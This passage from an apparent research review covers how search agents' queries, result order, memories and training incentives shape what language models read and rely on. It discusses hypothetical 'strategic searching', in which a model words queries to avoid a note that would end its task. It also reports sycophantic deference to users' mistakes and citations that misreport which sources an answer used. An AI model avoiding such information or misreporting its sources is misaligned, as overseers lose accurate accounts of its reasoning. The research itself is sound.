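Retrievers that use embeddings can have a similar problem, which *FVA-RAG* (2025) calls "premise-confirming retrieval bias." They find texts similar to the query, and these can share the query's assumptions. A user's mistake that gets into the query can therefore skew the results, even if the model has no preference about the answer.

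Searching for what one expects to find is also often sensible. Psychologists have argued about this since 1960, when Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tests only triples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, will always be told "yes", because the rule was any three increasing numbers. Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later pointed out that a test chosen to fit a guess can still refute it if the real rule is narrower than the guess. If the rule had been "increasing even numbers", someone who guessed "increasing numbers" and tried 1, 2, 3 would have learned at once that the guess was wrong.

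The same reasoning applies to searching for Corvane's name. If she had no connection to the Tables, the search would find nothing linking the two, and the model would have good reason for doubt. The check fails in these worlds because they contain false records that support the suggestion.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Wason's task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran with and without extended reasoning. Each model could propose up to 45 triples. The task has no memory store and the feedback is always true, so it isolates the choice of what to ask. All eleven models favored triples that fitted their current guess, trying only 0.14 to 0.72 triples that contradicted the guess for every one that fitted it.

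Models that tried more contradicting triples tended to discover more rules, but this explains only part of the difference between models. When extended reasoning was switched on, Qwen3-32B's ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, yet its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. Jhaveri and colleagues accept Klayman and Ha's point but defend Wason's measure. They argue that their own hidden rules are generally broad, and that tests that fit the guess are least informative when the rule is broad.

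### A wrong guess in a larger collection

A second experiment found almost no effect on retrieval. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on a public benchmark of hard research questions with about 100,000 documents. The models first answered without searching. The researchers then put a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own tentative guess and let the model search.

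To see whether the guess changed what Qwen3.5 found, they compared the first 50 pages it retrieved with and without the guess. Of all the pages that turned up in either run, an average of 63.87% turned up in only one. The figure was nearly the same, 63.77%, for two runs with identical setups. The guess made Qwen3.5's queries mention the guessed answer more often, by 9 points, but this had no detectable effect on how far its results differed from those of a run without the guess.

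The guess still affected the answers. The share of answers that named it rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended with the guessed answer, eight had retrieved a page containing the correct answer, but only three had opened it.

The two experiments differ in their models, retriever and number of searches allowed, among other things, but the most important difference may be what the store contained. Xiao and Yu put three documents supporting the wrong answer in every world, whereas nobody wrote documents to support the wrong guesses that Pagadala and colleagues used. Even a very one-sided query does little harm if the store holds nothing on that side. Stores of notes and past conversations could fall anywhere between these cases, and one with several copies of the same mistake would be more like Xiao and Yu's.

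### What the model sees first

A query also determines the order of the results. To measure the effect of order, Xiao and Yu made the first page of results always hold the same three documents: one supporting a wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one irrelevant. They then swapped the first two. With three calls, a model could search once and open both.

Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers in nine models, by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). Fable 5's missing responses again left its result uncertain. When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the relevant documents in full, with no searching, document order detectably affected only one of the ten, Qwen3-Next, by 7.5 points.

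The comparison can't establish that searching itself makes models sensitive to order, because the all-evidence condition changes other things too. Models don't have to open documents, and they see full text instead of nine-word extracts. They also see five relevant documents, three of which support the right answer, whereas the first page of search results shows one on each side. Xiao and Yu treat the condition as a reference point, not a matched test. Many of the models also avoided choosing an answer. GLM-5 did so in 89% of the search trials, which limits how large an effect it could show.

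Opus 5 mostly gave wrong answers because it read too little, while MiniMax usually gave them even after opening the right document. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the others. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

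A model won't necessarily open a document that ranks first in its search results. On 25 or 26 of their questions, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs, compared with 8% to 32% without this help.

What a model reads early can also change what it searches for later. A separate group, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Search Shapes Conclusions* with a publicly available research agent on 36 tasks about contested claims. In each pair of runs, the agent searched the same documents and began with the same query, but the results listed supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. The average stance of the first two documents it read differed by 0.58 between the two orderings, on a scale from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it).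 By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 63.9% of pairs and chosen a different sequence of documents in 75.0%.

Some of these pairs would probably have diverged anyway, as Qwen3.5's identical runs did. Xiao, Wang and colleagues limited this by using the same random draws to select documents in both runs of a pair, but finding that the queries differ is still weaker evidence than finding that they differ in a consistent direction.

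They looked for a consistent direction in a larger experiment, with 4,800 runs by two smaller models on questions from reviews of medical studies. In some runs the model picked which documents to read, and in others it read documents drawn uniformly at random. They also varied whether the model decided when to stop or always ran for ten rounds. They repeated every condition three times and measured how similar the effects on a given question were across repeats, on a scale where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean mostly noise. The effect of letting the model pick documents scored 0.68 for both models, and the effect of letting it decide when to stop scored about 0.10. This suggests that on a given question, a model's choice of documents tends to pull its reading the same way each time.

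The same group devised a method that estimates what the whole store supports from the few documents an agent read, using a record of how likely the agent was to pick each one. With the public agent, it reduced the error by 60% compared with averaging the documents read. But the group also proved that the search's influence can't be measured by comparing such estimates. A method that recovers the right answer however the agent searched will give the same estimate, on average, for two agents that read completely different documents, so the difference between the estimates averages zero. To measure the influence, an experimenter has to change how the agent searches and compare what it reads.

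### Dead ends

A model's earlier searches stay in its context, so an unproductive line of search could keep it from trying another. Xiao and Yu tested this by starting models partway through such a search. In one question, the model must find which organisation the curator of the (invented) Norwick Trials founded. The answer is four documents away, along a route that begins with a visiting delegation. A second route begins with the organising committee and leads to an unrelated company. Xiao and Yu put ten fabricated steps along the second route in the model's context, then told it to continue.

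They counted a model as having switched if at least one later search returned mostly documents from the productive route. With no history, every model switched every time. To allow for the effect of a long context, they also tried ten steps of irrelevant searching of the same length. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of worlds after the irrelevant history and 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched less often after the dead end, by between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and MiniMax was unaffected. (Fable 5's safety filter blocked the fabricated histories.)

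Another comparison described the same earlier work as either the model's own or a previous assistant's, and the attribution made no detectable difference to any model. These models seem to persist with a failing plan because the text is in their context, whereas people often persist because they chose the plan. One agent's failed approach could therefore hinder another agent that reads its notes.

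Fabricated histories may exaggerate the problem. In an exploratory version, the models did all the searching themselves, and Xiao and Yu rigged only the results of the first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 trials, but it switched in 24 of those. It failed mostly because it stopped searching before persistence could matter.

Repeating queries also tends to accompany failure on real research questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared models on the same question and found that those that repeated their queries more were slightly less likely to find a document containing the answer, by 1.9 points for each standard deviation of extra repetition. When models disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average and had found far more of the key documents. Long searches probably indicate difficulty more than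 they cause it.

Models can get stuck on a wrong answer even when nobody has planted one. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 in four search systems on 300 hard questions, using the live web. Another model read each run's queries and flagged runs in which at least half the searches pursued the same wrong answer. It flagged 6.7% to 9.7% of runs, depending on the system. In one example, the answer was a Kenyan actor, but the system kept searching for Filipina actresses after misleading early results.

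Vague searching was far more common than getting stuck on one wrong candidate, affecting 33.7% to 58.7% of runs. The threshold for counting a run as stuck is high, so a run that spent a third of its searches on one wrong candidate wouldn't count. Even so, when o3 failed on these questions, it more often searched vaguely than got stuck.

### Telling a model to look for the other side

If one-sided searching is mostly a habit, an instruction might correct it. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions with the wrong-suggestion test. In one condition, they told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the other, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the same wrong suggestion without an added instruction.

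| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The first instruction, a single sentence, restored nearly all the accuracy that Sol had lost because of the suggestion. It applies to the model's queries, while the second applies to the sources the model opens. This may explain why the second helped the two GPT models less, since a model can't open a source for a candidate that its searches never returned.

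Opening more counter-evidence does not explain the changes in accuracy for GLM-5 and MiniMax. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening counter-evidence about as often as before, so the instruction must have changed how it used documents it was already reading. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often under the first instruction and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu present these results as exploratory. xAI's first repairs to Grok were also added instructions, and MiniMax's result is a good reason to test such repairs on the model in question before relying on them.

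Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions adapted from research on people. The first was to pick a property of the last triple and try the opposite. The second was to track two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. They report that the share of rules discovered rose from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match the average for the six models that used extended reasoning. The other five discovered 19% of rules without help, 25% with the first instruction and 13% with the second, so the benefit seems to depend on a model being able to reason at length about the instruction.

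They then trained Qwen3 models on the outputs the models had produced under the first instruction. The trained models did better without any instruction, and some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. When the smallest model could retry maths problems it had got wrong, its final score on one competition set rose from 33% to 60%. Training can therefore change how a model tests its ideas.

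### Bias and strategy

A search is biased if something like the user's wording, the order of results or the model's earlier steps makes it lean towards one side. It is strategic if the model chooses the query for the effect the results will have on its own later context or behaviour. Both kinds use the selection channel, and a single query can look the same in either case.

None of these experiments shows a model searching strategically. Xiao and Yu supplied the suggestions, the order and the dead ends, and the models had no apparent stake in whether Vantiel or Corvane wrote the Tables. Luna followed correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, which is consistent with a habit of searching for whatever the user mentions. Nobody planted the wrong answers in Yen and colleagues' runs, but misleading early results are enough to explain the fixation.

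The experiments also provide no evidence against strategic searching, because none of them gave a model a reason to do it. A proper test would put something in the store that the model might prefer not to read, such as a note saying that whoever reads it must abandon the current task. The note's title would have to reveal enough for the model to guess its contents. The experimenter would then compare the model's queries with those it writes when an otherwise identical note has no such consequence. If the model avoided the note only when reading it would end the task, the consequence would be influencing its queries. If it avoided both notes equally, a bias would be the simpler explanation.

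The reason a model searched as it did makes no difference to a manager looking at five favourable records about a supplier, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to fix the problem. If the model searched out of habit, an instruction to look for counter-evidence can correct it, as it largely did for Sol. But a model that chose its queries for their effects could follow the same instruction and still word its searches to find only the weakest counter-evidence.

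## Which retrieved items the answer rests on

Two models can have the same documents in context and give different answers because they rely on different ones. In the formula from *Memento*, this is the factor p, the model's response to an item in its context. An operator who took over all the searching would not change p. MiniMax M2.5, for example, often opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer.

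No log records which items an answer depended on, so researchers have to work that out by experiment.

### Removing an item and running the model again

The usual test is to remove or alter one item, rerun the model with everything else unchanged, and compare the outputs. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) did this with 200 questions that require facts from more than one article. Given five passages per question, Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly. Removing one passage, preferably one that the model reported using, cut accuracy to 28.5%. Replacing the passage with one that didn't support the answer cut accuracy to 27.0%, and duplicating it made no difference. For GPT-5.2, removing a passage cut accuracy from 69% to 48%.

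GPT-5.2 still answered almost half the questions correctly after the removal. Some of those answers probably came from training, since even Qwen got 22% right with no passages. A model can also still answer correctly if another retrieved item supports the same answer.

In an invented example, a model has three items about a supplier: a delivery log showing three missed deliveries, a colleague's email about the same deliveries, and a favourable review. A researcher runs the model many times with every combination of the items.

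| Items in the context | How often the model recommends the supplier |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Review | 80% |
| Log | 15% |
| Email | 15% |
| Log and email | 10% |
| Log and review | 25% |
| Email and review | 25% |
| All three | 20% |

The answer rests mainly on the missed deliveries, which both the log and the email report. With all three items present, the rate is 20%, and removing both the log and the email raises it to 80%. Removing either one alone raises it by only 5 points, because the other still reports the missed deliveries. Removing the review alone lowers the rate by 10 points, so testing only single removals would make the review seem to matter most.

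The Shapley value is a fairer measure because it averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. The log changes the rate by −35 points if it comes first, −5 if it follows only the email, −55 if it follows only the review, and −5 if it comes last. Its average over the six possible orders is −23.3. The email's value is also −23.3 and the review's is +16.7, and the three values add up to the full change from 50% to 20%.

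Three items have only eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the computation by estimating each source's effect from as few as 32 reruns with different parts of the context removed.

Redundancy of this kind occurs in practice. Jain and Vedam found 51 questions for which the model had received two supporting passages. In 13.7% of them, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong.

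Removal tests also need controls. Deleting text shortens the context, which could itself affect the answer. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) reports that deleting the correct answer from the context lowered scores by 37 to 65 points out of 100, while deleting other text of the same length lowered them by 0 to 13. Outputs also vary when the input stays the same. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, reran GPT-5.4 on 120 identical inputs, its decision whether to cite a particular source flipped in 15% of them. They measured citations and not the content of answers, but anyone who runs each condition only once risks mistaking this sort of noise for reliance.

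### When a document contradicts the model's training

Early studies of this conflict seemed to give different results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages supporting a false answer, and the models adopted it about 96% of the time. But when the models saw passages on both sides, they favoured the one that agreed with their training.

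*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that these studies put models in different situations, and it tests several situations on the same questions. The questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works, and the "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

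| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, popular subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

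By default, then, these models nearly always followed one unsupported sentence over their training. They did so less often when their own earlier answer was in the conversation, especially on popular subjects. The earlier answer may not be the only cause, because the prompt in that condition also included a notice that a new source disagreed. For the three commercial models, an instruction to use their own knowledge had by far the largest effect. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore largely determine whether a retrieved item affects the answer.

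In smaller models, the wording of a question can strongly affect whether the answer comes from the supplied text or from training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 openly available models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models kept the learned answer more often, but rewording the question could change how often a model kept it by 80 percentage points or more.

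Irrelevant text also affected the answers. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers in which Pythia-2.8B followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. So if a query also retrieves unrelated text, that text can change how the model uses the item it was looking for.

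The recent results suggest that the older question of whether models trust documents or their training has no general answer, even for a single model. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between the two do little harm when a task requires little knowledge and a lot of harm when it requires a great deal.

### Position, repetition and style

A document's position in the context used to matter a great deal. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models, moving the document with the answer through a list of 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, a gap of 2.1 points could easily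 be chance. Some gaps were wider in other languages, and DeepSeek models performed more evenly across positions when they reasoned at length first.

This test was easy in one respect, because the other 19 documents were random and didn't compete with the right one. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used documents that argued opposite sides of contested yes-or-no questions. Order still had only a small effect on Llama-3.1-70B, which was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

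Usage logs can make a document's position in the search results seem to affect citation much more than it does. In Selvam and Ghosh's searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. But search engines try to put the best pages first, and the model's own queries produced the rankings. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped two documents that supported the same fact and kept the rest of the conversation fixed, the higher position raised the chance of citation by 7.9 percentage points in one experiment and had no effect in another. Most of the 42-point gap probably reflects what the documents contained and how well they matched the query.

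Repetition seems to be a stronger influence. Naphade gave models up to ten documents opposing their initial answer. In one condition these were distinct documents from the web, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. Gemini 2.5 changed its answer on 63.7% of questions with distinct documents and 75.6% with paraphrases, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Ten versions of one argument should count for less than ten separate arguments. (For Llama-3.1-70B, the advantage of paraphrases didn't hold when the context began with one document on each side.)

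OpenAI's GPT-4o models wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents came from websites, so part of the effect could be a preference for text written by a model. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models judging summaries favoured generated ones over human ones, even when a smaller model had written them. Labels can also affect a judgement. In an earlier experiment that *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes, Claude scored one human-written text higher when the label credited a rival model, while Gemini scored another lower. That experiment used only four texts, and its author considers the results unreliable.

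The evidence for this preference after retrieval is thin, because judging a summary is not the same as relying on it for an answer. There are better figures for the retriever, whose preference depends on its training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested a retriever called Contriever on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human text. Contriever scored +96.4 after training on human-written passages and −49.7 after training on model-written versions of them. The retriever's preference affects which passages reach the model's context, not how the model uses them.

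Selvam and Ghosh ran the closest test of how a source's style affects its citation after retrieval. They had a model rewrite the same source as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists. The prose version received roughly 2.7 citations per answer, and the structured version received about half a citation more. The structured version wasn't clearly more likely to be cited at least once.

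### Remembered opinions

A store of past conversations contains the user's opinions, and some of those are wrong. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such memories distort later answers. For example, a user might say that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks about it in neutral words, the memory system retrieves the old remark.

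DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly with no memory, but only 56.3% to 63.4% with any of seven memory systems. The share of answers that matched the user's mistake rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%. (It was above zero without memory presumably because many of the mistakes are popular ones.)

Giving the model the full text of the old conversations also reduced accuracy, to 61.7%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems make models defer to users more than plain chat history does, and that much of the increase comes from extraction, the step that condenses conversations into notes. If so, whoever writes the notes in a read-only store influences how much the model defers to users.

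Better retrieval wouldn't fix most of this. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the store holds both the user's preference and evidence against it, such as a favourite laptop and the specifications of a better one. With a memory system called A-Mem, Qwen3-8B received both every time but answered only 25.9% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.6% with the same system. Across all the tasks, 61% to 62% of Qwen's errors with three of the memory systems occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

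Telling DeepSeek to use memories only when appropriate raised its accuracy on the conflict task by 31.6 points when it had the full conversations and by 9.8 points with A-Mem. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks such as recommendations, where the model should have used the user's preferences. A general warning seems to make the model rely less on all memories, without making it much better at identifying which ones apply.

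### Why a citation is weaker evidence

A model's citations may not show which documents it relied on, because it writes them as part of the answer and can attach one to any document that seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this "post-rationalization". According to Jain and Vedam, that study found that up to 57% of citations didn't reflect genuine reliance.

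Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and better controls. They gave the model five passages per question and required a citation for every sentence. They copied four words from the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer and cited the episode.

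The citation moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, were no more faithful. The planted words do lend the episode summary some support, so a moved citation isn't always false, but the model had given the same answer before those words were added.

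Khan and Bhuyan's controls show how easily such tests can mislead. In another version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, 100% of answers cited that passage. With them, between 79% and 90% did, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

A different problem with more capable models is that they may cite relevant documents but answer mostly from their training. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten documents for each of 47 scientific questions. The models mostly cited relevant documents (90% of GPT-5.5's citations and all of Claude's matched the organisers' list), but a separate model, acting as judge, found that the cited documents supported only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's. For about 44% of each model's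 claims, it found no support in any of the ten documents. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mostly from their training, but they relied on a single judge and didn't run a removal test, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Asking the model directly is not much better. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question. Some misses may be near-ties, since removing one document from a large set often changes the answer little.

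A citation is still useful for checking whether a claim is true, but much less useful for working out why the model made the claim. A document the model never cites may have influenced the answer more than one it cites.

### When reliance affects later context

By itself, relying on a retrieved item affects only the current answer. The retrieved items are already in the context, and relying on one doesn't add or remove any.

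If the conversation continues, though, the answer becomes part of the context for the next turn. Suppose the model with the three supplier items relies on the missed deliveries and advises against renewing the contract. The user asks who else could do the job, and the model searches for other suppliers. If it had relied on the review instead, the user might have asked for a renewal letter, and the model would have searched for contract templates. The store and the first results are the same in both cases, but the model reads different things next.

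An earlier answer can also change how the model treats what it reads next, which seems to have happened when Claude and GPT-5.5 became less willing to accept a false sentence. The user's reaction also matters. When Xiang and colleagues followed DeepSeek's answers with "Are you sure?", average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. They think the question reinforces answers that memory has shaped. But accuracy fell even on tasks where the model was supposed to use the memory, so a simpler explanation is that the question leads the model to abandon good answers.

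When an agent works alone, its early results shape its later queries. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) identifies this as a problem for tracing errors. This dependence also complicates tests that remove a retrieved item to see whether the answer changes. If the agent searches again after the removal, its final answer may differ only because the new searches found different documents.

Researchers can separate the two effects by running the test in two ways. Selvam and Ghosh froze the whole conversation and regenerated only the final answer, which isolates the direct effect of whatever they changed. Letting the agent search again from the point of the removal gives the total effect. If removing an item changed the final answer in 10% of frozen runs and 30% of runs where the agent searched again, after allowing for how often unchanged reruns differ, roughly two thirds of the item's influence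 would have come through what the agent read afterwards.

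## What training rewards a query for

A model could learn to choose queries for their effect on its later context if training rewards it for that effect. Whether this happens depends on how developers score the model's work and on details of the training procedure that can look harmless.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning algorithms that change their own future inputs. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. A search agent changes its inputs more directly, because its queries fetch them.

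### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. The recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some users are easier to predict than others. If its training never connects its recommendations to later changes in the user base, the incentive stays hidden. A revealed incentive may still not be pursued, for instance because it's too hard to work out which articles will make people leave.

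If a search agent shows no sign of strategic querying, it may have nothing to gain, its training may hide the gain, or it may not be capable enough to achieve it. Its current behaviour would look the same in each case. But a change to the training procedure could reveal a hidden gain, and a more capable model could start to pursue one that a weaker model missed.

### A game against one's past self

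Krueger and colleagues built two deliberately simple tests to find out what reveals a hidden incentive. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The learner is meant to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect every time. If it cooperates most of the time, it fails the test, because its behaviour serves a future reward it was supposed to ignore.

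In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner fails if it accepts a worse prediction now to make its later predictions easier.

Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the rewards were unchanged and each learner still trained only on its immediate reward. The replacement step compares learners whose scores reflect the results of their own earlier moves, so those that cooperated with themselves could score well and be copied.

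The learners cooperate partly because the replacement step works over a longer period than they do. In a control experiment, the researchers swapped that step for an outer training loop. The learners again began to cooperate when the loop added up rewards over several steps, but not when it counted only one step.

The incentive can also affect behaviour without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, even though it too counted only the current reward. A learner tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although switching to defection would always give a higher reward at that step. This failure needed a contrived starting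 point, and without it the learner always settled on defection.

The proposed remedy, "context swapping", rotates the learners among parallel copies of the game, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training and eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

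Context swapping did much worse in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests more, and swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the change. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this case because the copies of the simulation become different over time, and the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another. The extra change in users' interests appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on less accurate ones would have missed it.

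### Credit within a session

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Zhou and colleagues note that researchers use it to teach models when and how to call tools.

Suppose a trainer samples eight runs on the same question and three end in the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.375. In a simple version of GRPO, every token the model wrote, including those in its queries, receives a credit equal to its run's reward minus this average, which is 0.625 for a correct run and −0.375 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens with positive credit more likely in that situation and those with negative credit less likely.

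Suppose a correct run contained three queries. The first found the name of a company's founder, the second found nothing useful, and the third used the founder's name to find the answer. All three receive 0.625. The second query's credit was luck, but similar queries will also appear in failed runs, so the luck tends to cancel out over many questions. That leaves each query's effect on the chance of a correct answer, including its effect through everything the model reads and writes afterwards.

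Within a session, then, the model's incentive to shape its own context is present and revealed. The query that found the founder's name didn't answer the question, but it made the successful query possible. Developers want the model to pursue this incentive, because a model that never learned to search this way would be a poor researcher.

Training of this kind seems to improve agents' answers. Zhou and colleagues list results for agents built on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven sets of questions. Four agents trained to search averaged between 39.6 and 51.8 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, while an untrained agent with web search averaged 35.2. Training changes how a model reads as well as how it searches, so not all of the gain comes from better queries.

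Training gives a query the same credit however it raised the score. In Xiao and Yu's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 30.5 points from a user's correct suggestion and lost 43.5 from a wrong one. At those rates, Luna's way of handling suggestions raises its average score if users are right more than 59% of the time. If the users in a training set were right more often than that, a reward for correct answers would reinforce searching for whatever name the user mentions. Nobody has shown that Luna picked up the habit this way, but even a well-designed reward could produce it.

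The same problem of shared credit arises when a separate component chooses what the model reads. In *UPLIFTMEM*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a component that picks memories one at a time for a language model whose parameters they left unchanged. They ran the model once with the chosen memories and once with none, and used the difference between the results to set a single weight, which they divided equally among the picks. A useless memory therefore gets as much credit as a good one picked alongside it.

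Training by results also makes the training data depend on the component's choices. If the component never picks a set of memories, that set is never tried, so a mistakenly low estimate of its value can persist. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on how often such a set can come up. For example, if reaching it takes one pick whose estimated benefit is 0.5 below the best available, and the setting that controls exploration is 0.1, any one route to that set has a probability of at most e^(−5), or 0.7%. They therefore added trial runs of neglected sets, choosing the sets whose results were most likely to change a decision. With the same number of trial runs, accuracy was 10.6 to 13.9 points higher than when the sets were chosen at random.

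An early preference can therefore persist without any incentive to preserve it, because untried alternatives generate no data. The same could happen to a model that writes its own queries if it stops trying a kind of search before learning what that kind is good for.

### Scoring each query on its own

A developer could instead reward each query for what it returned, for instance by checking whether the results included a relevant document. A query would then get no credit for its effects on later searches. In the example of the company founder, the first query would earn a reward only if a page about the founder counted as relevant.

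This hides most of the incentive to shape the later context, but it also discards information the model needs to search in several steps. The closest measurement comes from Liang and colleagues, who compared valuing a set of memories as a whole with scoring each memory independently. Independent scoring lowered accuracy by about 9 points for both models they tested. Memories in a set differ from queries in a sequence, but in both cases the value of one choice depends on the others.

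The Q-learning failures suggest that scoring each query separately might not completely hide the incentive. Suppose the trainer compares each query's score with the average for all queries. A query written after a productive search will tend to score above average, partly because the model already has a useful name or date. If the model tends to use the same style of query throughout a session, that style can be rewarded on later queries for information that earlier ones found. The trainer can prevent this by sampling several queries from the same point in the same session and comparing them only with each other, because they all start from the same context.

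### Credit across sessions

Training can reward a query for its effect on a later session only if the effect lasts until that session and the scoring connects the two. In a hypothetical case that meets both conditions, an agent searches a read-only store whose search engine ranks files partly by how often past sessions opened them. The agent can search only for the answer, or use part of its search budget to open files that a later session will need.

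| Choice in session 1 | Success rate in session 1 | Success rate in session 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight for the answer | 70% | 50% | 120 |
| Open files for the later session | 60% | 70% | 130 |

The query that goes straight for the answer gets more reward if the trainer scores the sessions separately, but the preparatory query gets more if the trainer scores the two transcripts together and credits both sessions with the total. This is the same trade-off as in the game against one's past self.

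If nothing carries over from one session to the next, training does not reward a query for its effect on later sessions, even if the trainer scores the transcripts together. The second session's result then only adds noise to the first session's score. So it makes sense to check what a "read-only" system keeps between sessions before considering how the trainer groups the transcripts.

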